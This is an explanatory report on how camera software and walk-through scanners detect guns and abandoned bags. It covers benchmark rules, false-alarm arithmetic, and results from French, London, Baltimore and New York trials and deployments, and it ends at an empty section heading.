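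It makes sense to have a conventional detector search the footage and a vision-language model check its alerts. *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* (2025) reports that vision-language models still lagged behind conventional systems at detecting objects. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. There seems to be no published figure yet for how many false gun alerts a vision-language model removes, or how many real guns it dismisses. The benefit remains a plausible guess until somebody measures both on a detector's actual alerts.

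### Measuring false alarms per camera per day

A set of selected images can't give a false alarm rate per camera-day, because it doesn't cover a measured length of time. The images also differ from ordinary footage. Of the 2,857 Monash images in CCTV-Gun, 2,852 show a handgun, and Yellapragada and colleagues discarded 650 of the González images because they showed neither a person nor a gun. That is reasonable for comparing how well networks locate guns, but a school camera mostly records scenes without guns, and often without people.

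Adding a few hundred gun-free images to a test set is not enough to show that a detector rarely raises false alarms. Dumitru and Spînu's test set has 444 images without a weapon. Even if their network had made no mistakes on these, the 3/T rule, with the number of images in place of time, would give an upper limit of 0.7% on the false positive rate per image. At one frame a second, that limit is about 580 false detections per camera per day. Single images also can't be used to test confirmation across frames, which is the main defence against false alarms in several of these systems.

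A useful benchmark would need continuous recordings of ordinary days from many cameras whose footage the developers had not used for training. The tester would fix the threshold in advance, run the complete system and count the alerts that remain after every automatic check, with a stated rule for merging repeated alerts about the same object. People would only have to look at the alerts, which is less work than drawing boxes on millions of frames.

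The example of 7,000 cameras used an assumed rate of one false alert per camera about every four months. To show with 95% confidence that a system does at least that well, a tester would need roughly 350 camera-days without a false alert, such as fifty cameras for a week. One week in one building would still be a poor sample, since it might not include winter coats or the school play. Spreading the same amount of recording over several sites and seasons would be better. Because the footage would show pupils and passers-by, the tester might have to run the software on the owner's premises instead of publishing the recordings.

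The benchmark would also need footage of guns, and real incidents are too rare to supply it. Actors could carry replicas past the same cameras at different distances and in different light, sometimes with a hand or sleeve covering part of the weapon, while others carried phones, umbrellas and power tools. The tester would record how many replicas triggered an alert, and how quickly. The detection and false alarm tests must use the same settings, because otherwise a vendor could quote its detection rate at a low threshold and its false alarm rate at a high one.

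## How does software decide that a bag has been left behind, and how often is it wrong?

Systems differ in how long a bag must stay still, and how far away its owner must be, before they treat it as abandoned. Luna, San Miguel and colleagues (2018), in *Abandoned Object Detection in Video-Surveillance*, compared more than 20 versions of such a system. Going by their percentages, the best one found 13 of 18 abandoned objects in short test videos without raising a false alarm. On new videos it found 11 of 12 but raised four false alarms.

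### What counts as abandoned?

A suitcase looks the same whether its owner is standing beside it or has left on a train. To decide that it has been abandoned, the software needs rules for what counts as a bag, who owns it, how far away the owner must be and for how long.

Many researchers have used the rules that came with PETS 2006, a set of seven short scenes that actors performed in front of four cameras at a railway station. The British government wrote different rules for i-LIDS, its video library for testing surveillance software. One i-LIDS test uses footage from an underground station, and *The i-LIDS User Guide* (Home Office, 2011) sets out when the software should raise an alert.

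| | PETS 2006 | i-LIDS |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whoever enters the scene with the bag | Whoever has the object on entering the clip |
| Distance | More than 3 metres from the bag | Outside a marked detection area |
| Waiting time before the alarm | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Earlier warning | After 30 seconds at more than 2 metres | None |

Suppose a woman puts her suitcase beside a bench at noon, walks ten metres to a timetable, reads it for two minutes and then leaves the platform. Under the PETS rules, the alarm is due a little after 12:00:30. Under the i-LIDS rules, it is due at about 12:03, and an alarm at 12:00:30 would count as false. Even if her partner stays with the suitcase, it counts as abandoned under both sets of rules, because only the person who brought it is considered its owner.

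PETS measures distance along the floor, so the software has to convert positions in the camera's picture to positions on the platform. Many systems use a simpler rule, which Luna and colleagues describe. Any person inside a circle around the object counts as attending it, and the circle's radius is either three metres or three times the object's width.

### Finding something that has stopped moving

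The older method compares live video with a stored picture of the empty scene, called the background, and marks every pixel that differs. It doesn't need to recognise a bag. The software has to keep updating the background because daylight changes and somebody may move a bench.

Many systems keep two models of the background, one that updates quickly and one that updates slowly. Comparing each pixel with both shows whether something there is moving or has stopped.

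| Differs from the fast background? | Differs from the slow background? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Something is moving |
| No | Yes | Something arrived and stopped |
| Yes | No | Something that had stopped has moved away |
| No | No | Ordinary background |

A suitcase that somebody has just put down differs from both backgrounds. After a few seconds the fast background includes the suitcase, while the slow one still shows bare floor. The software then adds to a score for those pixels in each frame where they look stationary, and subtracts from it when they don't. With a waiting time of 30 seconds and 25 frames a second, each addition is 1/750, so the score reaches one after 30 seconds if the pixels stay stationary.

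The software then groups the stationary pixels into objects and removes false candidates. A person detector rejects people who are sitting still. Another check compares the object's edges in the live picture and the background to distinguish an object left behind from one taken away, since both change the scene. Some systems then look for a person nearby, while others skip this step and report every stationary object.

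The slow background must not absorb the bag before the waiting time is over. Luna and colleagues ran two common background methods at their default speeds, and neither found any of the 18 objects. After they slowed the updates, the methods found 11 and 12. But a slower background takes longer to absorb a change in the lighting.

Using a single background image takes less computing, but *Comparison of Two Methods for Stationary Incident Detection Based on Background Image* (2025) points out that the software must then track objects to tell moving ones from stationary ones. That comparison used parked vehicles, which are larger and easier to see than bags.

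### Linking a bag to its owner

Newer systems start by recognising people and luggage. *A System for Real-Time Detection of Abandoned Luggage* (Vrsalovic, Lerga and Ivasic-Kos, 2025) describes one for airport cameras. The system examines a frame every quarter of a second, and a YOLO network draws boxes around the people and bags. Tracking software gives each box an ID, which is meant to stay with the same person or bag from frame to frame.

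When a bag first appears, Vrsalovic and colleagues' system links it to everyone within 40 pixels, roughly the height of a person in their footage. It raises an alert if the bag stays still and all those people remain outside that radius for more than ten seconds. Operators can change both the radius and the waiting time. A fixed radius in pixels covers more floor far from the camera than close to it, so one setting may not suit a whole platform.

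Someone else can also become an owner of the bag by staying near it long enough, picking it up or wheeling it away. So if two travellers take turns to go to the toilet, the system raises no alert, though the PETS rules would require one. But a stranger who waits beside an abandoned suitcase may also become its owner.

Some systems combine the two methods. *Enhanced Abandoned Object Detection through Adaptive Dual-Background Modeling and SAO-YOLO Integration* describes one that uses background models to locate suspicious objects and a neural network to classify them. This should filter out many shadows, since a network trained to recognise luggage is unlikely to classify a dark patch of floor as a suitcase.

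### What goes wrong on a crowded platform

On a busy platform, a man might put down his rucksack and stand next to it while other passengers hide him from the camera for 45 seconds. The software would lose track of him and start the timer. The person detector might also miss a woman in a dark coat who sits reading for four minutes, so the software would treat her as a stationary object.

Then the sun comes out and a roof beam casts a sharp shadow that stays for an hour. Finally, a cleaner moves a litter bin two metres. The software may flag the bin in its new position, and perhaps also the patch of floor where it stood.

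The table gives invented numbers for a day when passengers also leave two bags behind. For simplicity, each cause always lasts as long as in the example, and the bin triggers only one alert.

| Waiting time | Hidden owners | Seated people | Shadows | Moved bins | Abandoned bags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3% |
| 60 seconds | 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 13% |
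| 5 minutes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 40% |

Waiting five minutes instead of 30 seconds removes 60 of the 63 false alarms, but it also delays every correct alert by four and a half minutes, by which time the owner may be on a train. Waiting does little to remove false alarms caused by the shadows and the bin, which stay where they are, so those need other checks. According to *Robust Detection of Abandoned Object for Smart Video Surveillance in Illumination Changes*, one earlier method handled temporary lighting changes by storing old backgrounds, but could not cope with lasting ones.

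The table is also based on the assumption that a longer wait never causes the software to miss a bag. On a real platform, people keep walking in front of the bag, and each interruption can lower the bag's score or make the software lose track of it. If the software counts anyone nearby as the owner, a crowd can also prevent it from detecting that the bag has been abandoned. In one PETS scene, the owner leaves his suitcase and five other people then walk close to it.

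Vrsalovic and colleagues say that detecting abandoned luggage in dense crowds is often impractical, and that current systems cannot overcome the problem of losing track of people and bags when they hide one another from view. This is a serious limitation because railway stations are among the places most likely to buy the software.

### Benchmark results

Luna and colleagues' main test included only 18 objects. Six were parked cars, and another six came from two incidents, each filmed by three cameras. The best system's 13 detections therefore give only a rough idea of how many bags it would find in a station.

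Changing only the person detector had a large effect on false alarms. With the weakest detector, the system found the same 13 objects but raised about five false alarms, compared with none with YOLOv2. Some of the false alarms were people standing or sitting still, as in the platform example.

The absence of false alarms is weak evidence because Luna and colleagues chose the best combination of methods using those same videos. The footage also seems to total well under an hour. By the 3/T rule, even a system with no false alarms in a full hour could still average about 70 a day on each camera.

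The eight new videos were a fairer test. The best system's precision fell from 100% to 73%, though its detection rate rose from 72% to 92%. A simpler system found the same share of objects with a precision of 26%, which implies about 31 false alarms, compared with 4 for the best system. The simpler system was much faster. On an ordinary desktop computer, versions with the more accurate background method took about 1.2 seconds per frame, while the faster versions took about 0.15 seconds. Modern hardware has presumably made the accurate method more practical.

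The 2025 system recognises objects much better. Its network scored 88 for average precision in finding people and luggage, and 86 for small objects alone. Most of the improvement came from training on similar footage. Another network in the study scored 3 on images from Düsseldorf airport before such training and 86 afterwards. The training images included some from the same airport, so the score would probably be lower at a station with different cameras.

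These scores are based on the boxes drawn in single images, so they do not measure what share of abandonment alerts are false. Even good networks in the study missed about one person or bag in five at the setting used. Tracking can make up for a brief miss, but if the network keeps missing an owner for ten seconds, the system may raise a false alarm. Vrsalovic and colleagues tested the complete system on several scenarios, including a group sharing a suitcase, and report that it handled the simpler ones without false alarms.

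Nobody appears to have repeated the 2018 comparison using detectors from 2025 and 2026. Detectors have clearly become better at recognizing bags, but it is unclear how much this has reduced false alarms about abandoned ones.

### When is a false alarm worse than a miss?

The Home Office's i-LIDS test used far more footage. Companies could develop their software on two public sets of about 24 hours each, but the evaluation used a third, hidden set. The footage included both acted incidents and ordinary activity. If a system raised no false alarms in 24 hours of footage, the upper limit on its false alarm rate would be about three a day, compared with about 70 a day if it raised none in one hour.

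The test also gave the software only ten seconds to raise an alert once a bag met the definition. If the alert came later, for example after 15 seconds, it counted as false and the bag counted as missed.

The Home Office combined misses and false alarms into one score between 0 and 1. If a is the number of correct alerts, b the number of false alarms and c the number of misses, the formula in the guide works out as:

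score = (1 + α)a / ((1 + α)a + b + αc)

The number α sets how much a miss matters compared with a false alarm. For abandoned bags, the Home Office used an α of 0.35 when the software alerted an operator live, so one false alarm lowered the score as much as nearly three misses. It used an α of 35 when the software only marked video for later analysis, so one miss lowered the score as much as 35 false alarms.

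Applied to the two systems that Luna and colleagues tried on new videos, these weights give very different verdicts:

| System | Correct alerts | False alarms | Misses | Live score | Recording score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 11 | 4 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Faster | 11 | 31 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.86 |

About three quarters of the faster system's alerts are false. It is still almost as good for recording, but it is far worse for live alerts because an operator has to deal with each one as it arrives.

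The live weighting is the reverse of ZeroEyes' approach to guns, which puts detection first. This makes some sense because most abandoned bags are harmless, so missing one usually does no damage. The Home Office also used a lower α for bags than for its other live tests, such as 0.55 for parked vehicles and 0.65 for people approaching a security fence. But the test gave a missed bomb the same weight as a missed newspaper.

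A system needed a score of at least 0.7 on the public test set to enter the official evaluation. The Home Office kept the higher pass mark secret, so the public can't work out from a certificate how many false alarms to expect. A smaller share of alarms would also be correct in a station where people left fewer bags than the actors did in the test.

### Following the owner through French stations

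Staff can resolve an alert about a bag more easily if they can find the owner. The European Union has funded research on this for years. One project, SUBITO, aimed to detect an abandoned bag quickly, identify who had left it and work out where that person had gone. A later project, PREVENT PCP, applied the same idea in stations that were in operation.

SNCF, the French national railway, tested the software in 2024 on 100 cameras at the Gare du Nord and 70 at the Gare de Lyon in Paris, and on 87 at Saint-Charles in Marseille. The tests began between February and April and were due to end on 30 August. They were separate from France's Olympic trial of camera software.

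SNCF told passengers that it was only measuring how well the algorithms worked. It said that staff would not act on the alerts in real time, that it would delete the images within 14 days and that the software would not process biometric data. According to SNCF's internal presentation, the software was eventually meant to alert operators live, follow the owner from camera to camera and help staff reach that person before they left the station, which could spare passengers an evacuation over a forgotten suitcase.

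The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, while the tests were under way. Its complaint, *Réclamation au titre de la loi No 78-17 du 6 janvier 1978*, argues that following someone across cameras involves biometric data. The software has to record features such as clothing, build or gait and look for them in other images. In the group's view, this uniquely identifies the person even if nobody learns their name. The complaint cites European guidelines that treat tracking visitors by their physical characteristics as biometric identification.

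SNCF argued that the software used no characteristics strictly unique to one person. That is plausible for a red coat, which many passengers might be wearing. But the software was meant to pick one passenger out of a crowd, and a combination of common features could do that. Whether the complaint succeeds on this point therefore depends partly on what "unique" means in law.

La Quadrature du Net also argues that merely detecting the bag is biometric, because the software must single out each person and analyse whether they are leaving something behind. This argument is weaker as a general claim, because software that compares two backgrounds can find a stationary bag without following anybody, although it will raise more false alarms about bags whose owners are nearby. A station could use that method and leave the search for the owner to an operator.

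The legal basis for the tests is also disputed. SNCF relied on its "legitimate interest". The complaint argues that SNCF's security staff exercise police powers, so the tests fall under Title III of the French Data Protection Act, where a legitimate interest is not enough. According to EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, Title III puts the EU's Law Enforcement Directive into French law. If the data are biometric, the Act also requires "absolute necessity". La Quadrature du Net says SNCF cannot show this, since cleaners, drivers and security staff can report abandoned bags without analysing everyone who passes a camera.

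SNCF had discussed the project with the regulator well before the tests. The minutes of a February 2021 meeting, *PREVENT PCP* (2021), record open questions about who would share legal responsibility for the data, and plans for further talks on anonymising images.

### A correct alert about a harmless bag

The i-LIDS list of abandoned objects includes rucksacks and suitcases, but also bottles, drinks cans and newspapers. An alert for an abandoned newspaper would therefore count as correct. In the platform example, even perfect software would report two bags a day, and both might be harmless.

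SNCF said it wanted to link a bag to its owner partly to understand the owner's intention. Someone who puts down a suitcase and joins the queue for coffee has probably not planted a bomb. But a forgetful passenger may walk away in the same way as an attacker, so staff still have to reach the owner or have somebody examine the bag to find out what is in it.

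## What have trials and daily use of camera systems shown?

During the 2024 Olympic Games, two French railway operators found that 62% and 78% of their software's alerts about abandoned objects were false. By their own tests, fewer than one alert in ten was useful. Nobody seems to have published enough data from real use of gun detection to calculate its detection rate or precision. The available evidence consists of one small French test, alert totals from an American school district, a shooting that the cameras missed and the vendors' own tallies.

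### The French Olympic trial

A law of 19 May 2023 let French police and transport operators run detection software on live security video at sporting, cultural and recreational events that faced a serious threat. A decree listed eight things the software could look for, including abandoned objects and weapons. The law also required an evaluation, and the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) gives the results for each operator. Some committee members came from the services that used the software and others were independent, but all approved the technical findings.

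The Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris metro operator RATP and the town of Cannes took part. Between April and December 2024 they used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras, at a total cost of roughly €0.9 million. The three operators in the Paris region used software from Wintics, and Cannes used a product from a competitor, Videtics.

The interior ministry chose the suppliers after a national laboratory tested five products on specially made video. Bidders didn't have to offer bag or weapon detection, and Wintics left weapons out because it thought its software wasn't good enough at finding them. As a result, only Cannes tested gun detection. The Paris police saw little use for abandoned-object alerts in the street and didn't use them, so nearly all the evidence on bags comes from the two railways.

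The software could report that a bag had been left but could not look for its owner. PREVENT PCP, the European project described earlier, was meant to do that, but the new law led SNCF and RATP to cancel the operational tests they had planned for the project in 2024. The Olympic software also did not learn from the footage it analysed. Operators could change its settings, such as the area to watch or the number of people that counted as a crowd, but only the vendor could retrain it.

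### Bags on the railways

The table gives the railways' counts for abandoned objects. The last row includes the Olympics.

| Operator and period | Alerts | False alarms | Correct about the object | Useful, by the operator's own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 (78%) | 42 (22%) | 2 (1%) |
| SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 168 (62%) | 102 (38%) | 21 (8%) |
| SNCF, six events over 56 days | 629 | 423 (67%) | 206 (33%) | Not given |

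The SNCF and RATP figures for useful alerts are not comparable. SNCF counted objects that deserved a closer look, such as suitcases and opaque rubbish bags. RATP seems to have counted only the alerts that its reviewers passed on to the security control room, which is a much stricter test.

Of SNCF's 168 false alarms during the Olympics, 94 came from station furniture and 35 from reflections, puddles and changes in the light. At the Gare du Nord, staff had put out extra furniture for the Games after the software was set up. The weather had also been fine during set-up, but it later rained heavily.

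The software also mistook people who were sitting or standing still for objects, particularly homeless people. The Comité d'évaluation considered this more serious than confusing a bench with a bag. In other cases the software detected a real bag but missed its owner, who might be sitting down, wearing clothes the same colour as the floor or standing with the luggage in front of their legs.

The system missed abandoned bags when a stranger stopped beside them. It usually identified personal luggage correctly when the floor around the bag was empty, but stations are crowded just after a stadium event ends.

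Even the correct alerts were mostly of little use, since 81 of SNCF's 102 were for harmless cleaning equipment. More training might remove such alerts, because a floor-cleaning machine doesn't look much like a suitcase.

The same software did much better at detecting people in forbidden areas. About 26% of SNCF's intrusion alerts over the six events were false, as were about 21% of RATP's during the Olympics. Detecting intrusions is easier than determining whether a bag has an owner, because the software only has to detect whether somebody has crossed a line.

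The counts give a rough false alarm rate per camera, which the laboratory studies could not. During the Olympics, RATP ran the software for 20 days on 300 video feeds at a time and had seven or eight false bag alerts a day, about one per feed every 40 days. If the software checked only some of those feeds for bags, the rate per feed was higher. SNCF also averaged between seven and eight false bag alerts a day over its 56 days.

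That is little work for a control room, but at the same rate RATP's whole network of more than 14,000 cameras would produce about 350 false bag alerts a day. SNCF had 11,000 cameras in the Paris region and also analysed no more than 300 at once, partly because more would have needed extra servers and partly because the vendor charged for each camera.

Nobody knows how many bags the software missed. Measuring this would have required people to watch the same video or leave bags in front of the cameras on purpose. The committee asked for checks on samples of footage, but only some operators did any, and only occasionally. SNCF searched its incident reports for events that the software should have caught and found none. This is weak evidence, because a bag that the software missed and nobody reported would not appear in those reports.

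### Why the operators' results differed

Early use went far worse in Cannes than on the railways. During the film festival in May 2024, the city's 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts of all kinds in 13 days, or one every 30 seconds, with a single police officer on each shift to review them. The officers reviewed 25,639 alerts, and none required anyone to go to the scene. By comparison, SNCF's system produced about 28 alerts a day on as many as 300 cameras.

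Preparation probably explains much of the difference. At first, SNCF spent nearly two weeks adjusting the software before each event, and RATP spent ten days on it before the Olympics. Cannes had four days, because an interior ministry representative had to be present throughout. A badly drawn detection area can by itself cause repeated false alerts. On a station platform, for example, a passenger's head and shoulders may appear to be over the track when their feet are well behind the edge.

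The software made fewer mistakes when cameras were close to what they were filming, and it worked better in corridors than in open spaces. But cameras within easy reach are easier to damage or steal, so operators often mount them high up, where they give the software a poorer picture.

RATP had a higher share of false bag alerts than SNCF, although both used Wintics and RATP's cameras were usually less than three metres from the ground. One possible reason is how the operators handled repeated alerts. RATP allowed a camera to repeat the same type of alert after 30 seconds, so as not to miss anything on a crowded network, so one misidentified bench could count as a false alarm many times. The two operators also drew up their own rules for what counted as a correct alert. The gap between 62% and 78% may therefore have little to do with how well the software worked in each place.

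### Guns in Cannes

At the film festival, the Videtics software mistook people for gunmen when they stretched out an arm or scratched their nose. It also missed some of the guns that police officers were carrying, especially those held close to the body.

Results improved at later events, including a Christmas market. Cannes chose lower-mounted cameras, the vendor adjusted the settings, and the town raised the threshold to reduce the number of alerts. At the market, the software detected the weapons of soldiers on patrol, which it had failed to do in May. It also detected toy pistols and an imitation weapon won at the funfair. It still produced a significant number of false alarms, often from bag straps and pushchairs.

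Police went to check only one alert across all of the town's events. It was for a blunt katana, a prize from one of the stalls.

The Comité d'évaluation gives no count of gun alerts, correct or false, so it's impossible to say how much better the second round was. The soldiers' weapons are also an easy test. A rifle across the chest is in plain view and much larger than a pistol, so detecting one doesn't show that the software would detect a handgun held against somebody's leg. The higher threshold may have made the software more likely to miss such a handgun.

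### The users' view and the Senate's

Most users wanted to keep the software. Five of the six SNCF video operators who answered an internal survey favoured continuing. One said the false alerts didn't bother him because he could always see what had caused them. Opinions on bag detection were more mixed. Staff in Cannes found the first test discouraging but were satisfied after the later ones. A Paris police officer was less enthusiastic, saying the technology was perhaps the future but not the present.

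RATP called bag detection extremely valuable, even though RATP had forwarded only two of 193 alerts during the Olympics. Like SNCF, it argues that early alerts help staff find the owner before anyone has to close part of a station. That makes sense, but the trial produced hardly any examples. SNCF sent out staff for only one abandoned object, at the Gare du Nord during the Paralympics, and that case still led to a security cordon and a visit from a dog team.

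The users' approval is good evidence that the workload from 300 cameras was bearable, but weaker evidence that the software worked. All eleven SNCF staff in the trial had volunteered to take part.

RATP stated that alerts had led directly to 62 operational interventions. According to the committee, these were 62 cases that reviewers passed to the control room, and only a few of them led anyone to go to the scene. The Paris police counted one intervention, and SNCF counted seven, six of which were for people in forbidden areas.

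Supporters attribute these low numbers to the Olympics, when so many police were in the streets and stations that the software had little to add. SNCF avoided using it at stations near the Stade de France for this reason. This is a convincing explanation for the few interventions, but not for the false alarms, because the number of officers nearby doesn't affect whether the software mistakes a puddle for a suitcase.

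The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, was more cautious than the users. Its *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025) describes the results as too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the system permanent or dropping it. It favours another trial period, with longer deployments outside major events, more freedom for operators to choose their software and a more independent evaluation committee. This is a fair reading of the evidence on bags and guns, but a longer trial will settle the matter only if someone also measures how often the software misses them.

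### From one summer to the end of 2030

The original trial ended on 31 March 2025. A second law, dated 20 March 2026, revived it until the end of 2027, according to a summary by opponents in the Assemblée nationale. Two months later, senators voted to continue it until 31 December 2030 as part of a law-and-order bill known as Ripost.

In the debate, reported in Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*, the Socialist senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie said that the software was uneven on abandoned objects and did not work on weapons. The evaluation committee also found it uneven on abandoned objects, but her claim about weapons goes further than the committee did, since it noted progress in Cannes. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, replied that the software was indispensable and only helped human operators who had too many screens to watch. He had been head of the Paris police during the trial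 and had called for its renewal in September 2024, before the evaluation was finished.

In June, the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, adopted *Amendement N°CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026), which deleted the extension. The government then proposed an amendment in the Assemblée to restore it, and the final law of 18 August 2026 contains it.

The law also extends the trial beyond events to buildings and other public places particularly exposed to attack (Clubic, 2026). The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, limited authorisations for permanently threatened sites to renewable three-month periods. In early October, lawyers were still waiting for the ministerial order that would list the sites. According to Clubic, Stéphane Peu, a member of parliament who reported on security at the Games, could cite only one case in which the software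 had been useful, when it found a lost mushroom picker.

### Willesden Green

Transport for London ran a similar trial at one Underground station, Willesden Green in north-west London. It tested 11 algorithms on live video from October 2022 to the end of September 2023. Matt Burgess described the trial for WIRED in *London Underground Is Testing Real-Time AI Surveillance Tools to Spot Crime* (2024), using documents he obtained under freedom of information law.

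The software looked for brandished guns and knives, aggressive behaviour, people on the tracks and fare dodging, among other things. It issued more than 44,000 alerts at one station, or about 120 a day. Station staff received 19,000 of these in real time, or about 52 a day.

The documents record that the software flagged children as possible fare dodgers when they followed their parents through the ticket barriers, and that it could not distinguish folding bicycles from ordinary ones. The first error resembles the French problem with bags, because the software detected the event correctly but lacked the context to interpret it.

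Police officers helped with weapons detection by holding a machete and a gun in front of the cameras while the station was closed. This gave the developers examples to work with, but testing in an empty station is a poor way to measure how often passengers' phones and umbrellas set off an alert. The total number of alerts doesn't help either, because it combines weapons with fare dodging and everything else.

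### Thousands of alerts in Baltimore County

Baltimore County's schools have used Omnilert's gun detection since 2023 and are one of the few places with a public record of everyday use. Maryland's inspector general for education examined the system in late 2025, after the Kenwood High School incident and several complaints that it was ineffective. The Banner reported that, according to the official record, the system had produced thousands of alerts, fewer than 1% of which needed a police response.

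A lawyer for plaintiffs in a lawsuit has given a more precise figure of 12 false positives a day. Neither the school district nor the inspector general has endorsed it, and a high number helps the lawyer's case. But it is compatible with the official total, since 12 a day would come to about 8,800 in two years.

If the lawyer is right, each camera would raise a false alert about once every 19 months based on the district's count of just over 7,000 cameras, or about once every 26 months based on the inspector general's count of 9,500. The counts may differ because they date from different times, or because one includes cameras that were not running the software.

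Either rate would be very low for a single camera, and is about a fifth of the 60 false alerts a day in the earlier worked example. The inspector general's 1% would then mean that fewer than 88 alerts in two years required a call to the police, or less than one a week. This count leaves out police responses to alerts that did not require a call, as at Kenwood, where officers went to the school over an alert that reviewers had already cancelled.

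According to the figures, the reviewers have many alerts to reject. Judging the complaint that the system is ineffective would also require knowing how many of the remaining alerts showed real guns, and whether anyone in the district's schools displayed a gun that the software missed.

### The gun that the cameras missed

In the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, described earlier, a 17-year-old student killed one student, wounded another and then shot himself. Omnilert's software raised no alert about his pistol.

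News reports said that the gun was not visible from the cameras' positions. Omnilert's spokesperson told Undark only that the student had not brandished it in view of a camera running gun detection, which does not rule out that a camera without the software had a view of it. The company has since advised schools to turn on gun detection for every eligible camera "where feasible".

From the vendor's point of view the detector made no mistake, because no gun was visible to it, but that distinction matters little to a school. The chance that an alert about an armed person reaches the police is the product of three probabilities: that the gun comes into view of a camera running the software, that the software flags it, and that the reviewer passes the alert on. In the earlier example, the software detected 80% of visible guns and the reviewer passed on 95% of those detections. If half of all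 attackers show the gun to such a camera in time, the system alerts the police to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 38%, of attackers.

With these numbers, a perfect detector would raise the figure only to about 48%, while covering three quarters of attackers instead of half would raise it to 57%. Omnilert's advice therefore makes sense, but every extra camera can raise false alerts, and the vendor may charge for it, as Wintics did in France. Some places, such as restrooms, will still be uncovered.

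### What the vendors' tallies leave out

ZeroEyes' total of more than 1,000 guns, fake and real, is the best-known claim of success for camera software.

At the Christmas market in Cannes, the software detected several soldiers' rifles, some toy pistols and a funfair prize. All of these detections were right or understandable, but the police found nobody dangerous. Judged by the total number of guns detected, the market would count as a success, even though there was no evidence that the software had made it any safer.

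To judge the claim, a school would need to know how many of the 1,000 guns were real, and how many of those belonged to people who were not entitled to carry them. It would also need the number of alerts ZeroEyes sent about objects that were not guns, to calculate precision after review. It could work out the software's own false alarm rate from the number of images the analysts rejected, the number of cameras and how long they ran. ZeroEyes' analysts look at every detection, so the company presumably has most of these figures.

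It can't work out the detection rate from its own records, though. Doing so would require searching police and school reports for guns that people carried openly on its customers' premises, or running tests with replicas like those described earlier.

There is also little or no evidence that gun-detection systems have prevented a shooting in a real setting, according to a 2024 paper in the *Security Journal* cited by Undark. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote the paper, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how successful they are in the real world.

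## How often do walk-through scanners stop people who carry no weapon?

Published alert rates for walk-through scanners range from about 5% to 30% of people screened, and most of the people who set off an alert had no weapon. At one school, the rate reached 50% after staff raised the sensitivity to catch knives. False alarm counts are easier to find for scanners than for cameras, partly because the guard's search shows whether the alert was right.

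### How a scanner senses metal

The Evolv Express surrounds each visitor with a weak, low-frequency alternating magnetic field. The field drives small electric currents in any metal that passes through and magnetises iron and steel. The metal then gives off a faint field of its own, which the scanner measures. The software uses this measurement to estimate the object's size, shape and composition, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ferguson, 2024). The software then compares the result with stored patterns for weapons.

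The sensors do not produce a picture of the object, so a harmless thing with similar metal in it can match a weapon's pattern. For example, a steel water bottle is a metal tube like a gun barrel, and a laptop has a lot of metal in one place. CBS News reports in *NYC's subway weapons scanning pilot program "objectively a failure," critics say* that a reporter's iPad set off an Evolv scanner in 2022 and again in 2024 because its metal resembled the cylinder of a gun. IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, argues in *Why We Believe Evolv Express Is Not Actually Intelligent* that the scanner cannot properly tell small knives from phones or guns from laptops.

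Raising the scanner's sensitivity works like lowering the threshold in camera software, and makes the scanner flag smaller or less typical pieces of metal. A 2026 Evolv sales brief about one school shows how steeply this can increase alerts. The sensitivity scale runs from A to G, and the last column is for a school that sends bags through Evolv's X-ray machine, eXpedite, instead of the scanner.

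| Sensitivity | Alert rate, bags go through the scanner | Alert rate, bags go through eXpedite |
|---|---|---|
| D | 5% | 1% (estimate) |
| E | 27% (estimate) | 2% |
| F | 43% (estimate) | 6% |
| G | 60% (estimate) | 16% (estimate) |

Going up one level from D would have increased alerts more than fivefold. Even the 5% at level D depended on students passing their laptops around the scanner. The much lower figure in the last column leaves out the X-ray machine's own alerts, which Evolv says are not available. The school also moved to a newer model of the scanner at the same time, so the X-ray machine may not account for all of the improvement.

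Evolv could tune the software to ignore laptops, but its brief warns that the scanner might then miss certain types of weapons too.

### The New York subway pilot

In the summer of 2024, New York police tried Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The department reported 2,749 scans, 118 false positives and 12 knives, and did not mention any guns, according to City & State's *The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways*.

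The police put the false positive rate at 4.29% by dividing the 118 false alerts by all 2,749 scans. An article published by Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College in New York, put it at 90% (more precisely, 90.8%). It divided the same 118 by the 130 alerts, assuming that each knife had triggered an alert.

Both percentages are correct. The 4% is close to the false positive rate as defined earlier, which leaves out the 12 people with knives and comes to 4.31%. The 91% means that precision was about 9%. The 4% is more useful to a rider who wants to know the chance of an unnecessary search, and the 91% to an officer deciding how to approach someone the scanner has just flagged.

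Precision may have been even lower. ABC News reported in *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* that the police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that riders may carry. A lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, which opposed the pilot, told CBS News that she believed the knives were legal because the police reported no arrests. If she is right, all 12 detections were of harmless items.

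The four-sentence police statement left out how long each screening took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many riders refused. The police also could not say how many weapons the scanners missed, because finding out would have required searching people who triggered no alert.

The pilot was also too small to show much about guns. It found none in 2,749 scans, but by the 3/T rule, as many as one rider in about 900 could still be carrying a gun that the scanner would detect. That would be more than 4,000 of the roughly four million daily riders. Anyone with a gun could also have seen the scanner and used another entrance.

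City Hall defended the pilot as a deterrent, and a police spokesperson said there had been no shootings at the stations involved. But violent crime is rare in the subway, so a month without a shooting at 20 stations was likely even without the scanners. The city had paid nothing for the pilot and had signed no contract when it published the results. Before the pilot began, Evolv's chief executive had told investors that subways were not a good use for the product.

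### One hospital, 51,000 alerts

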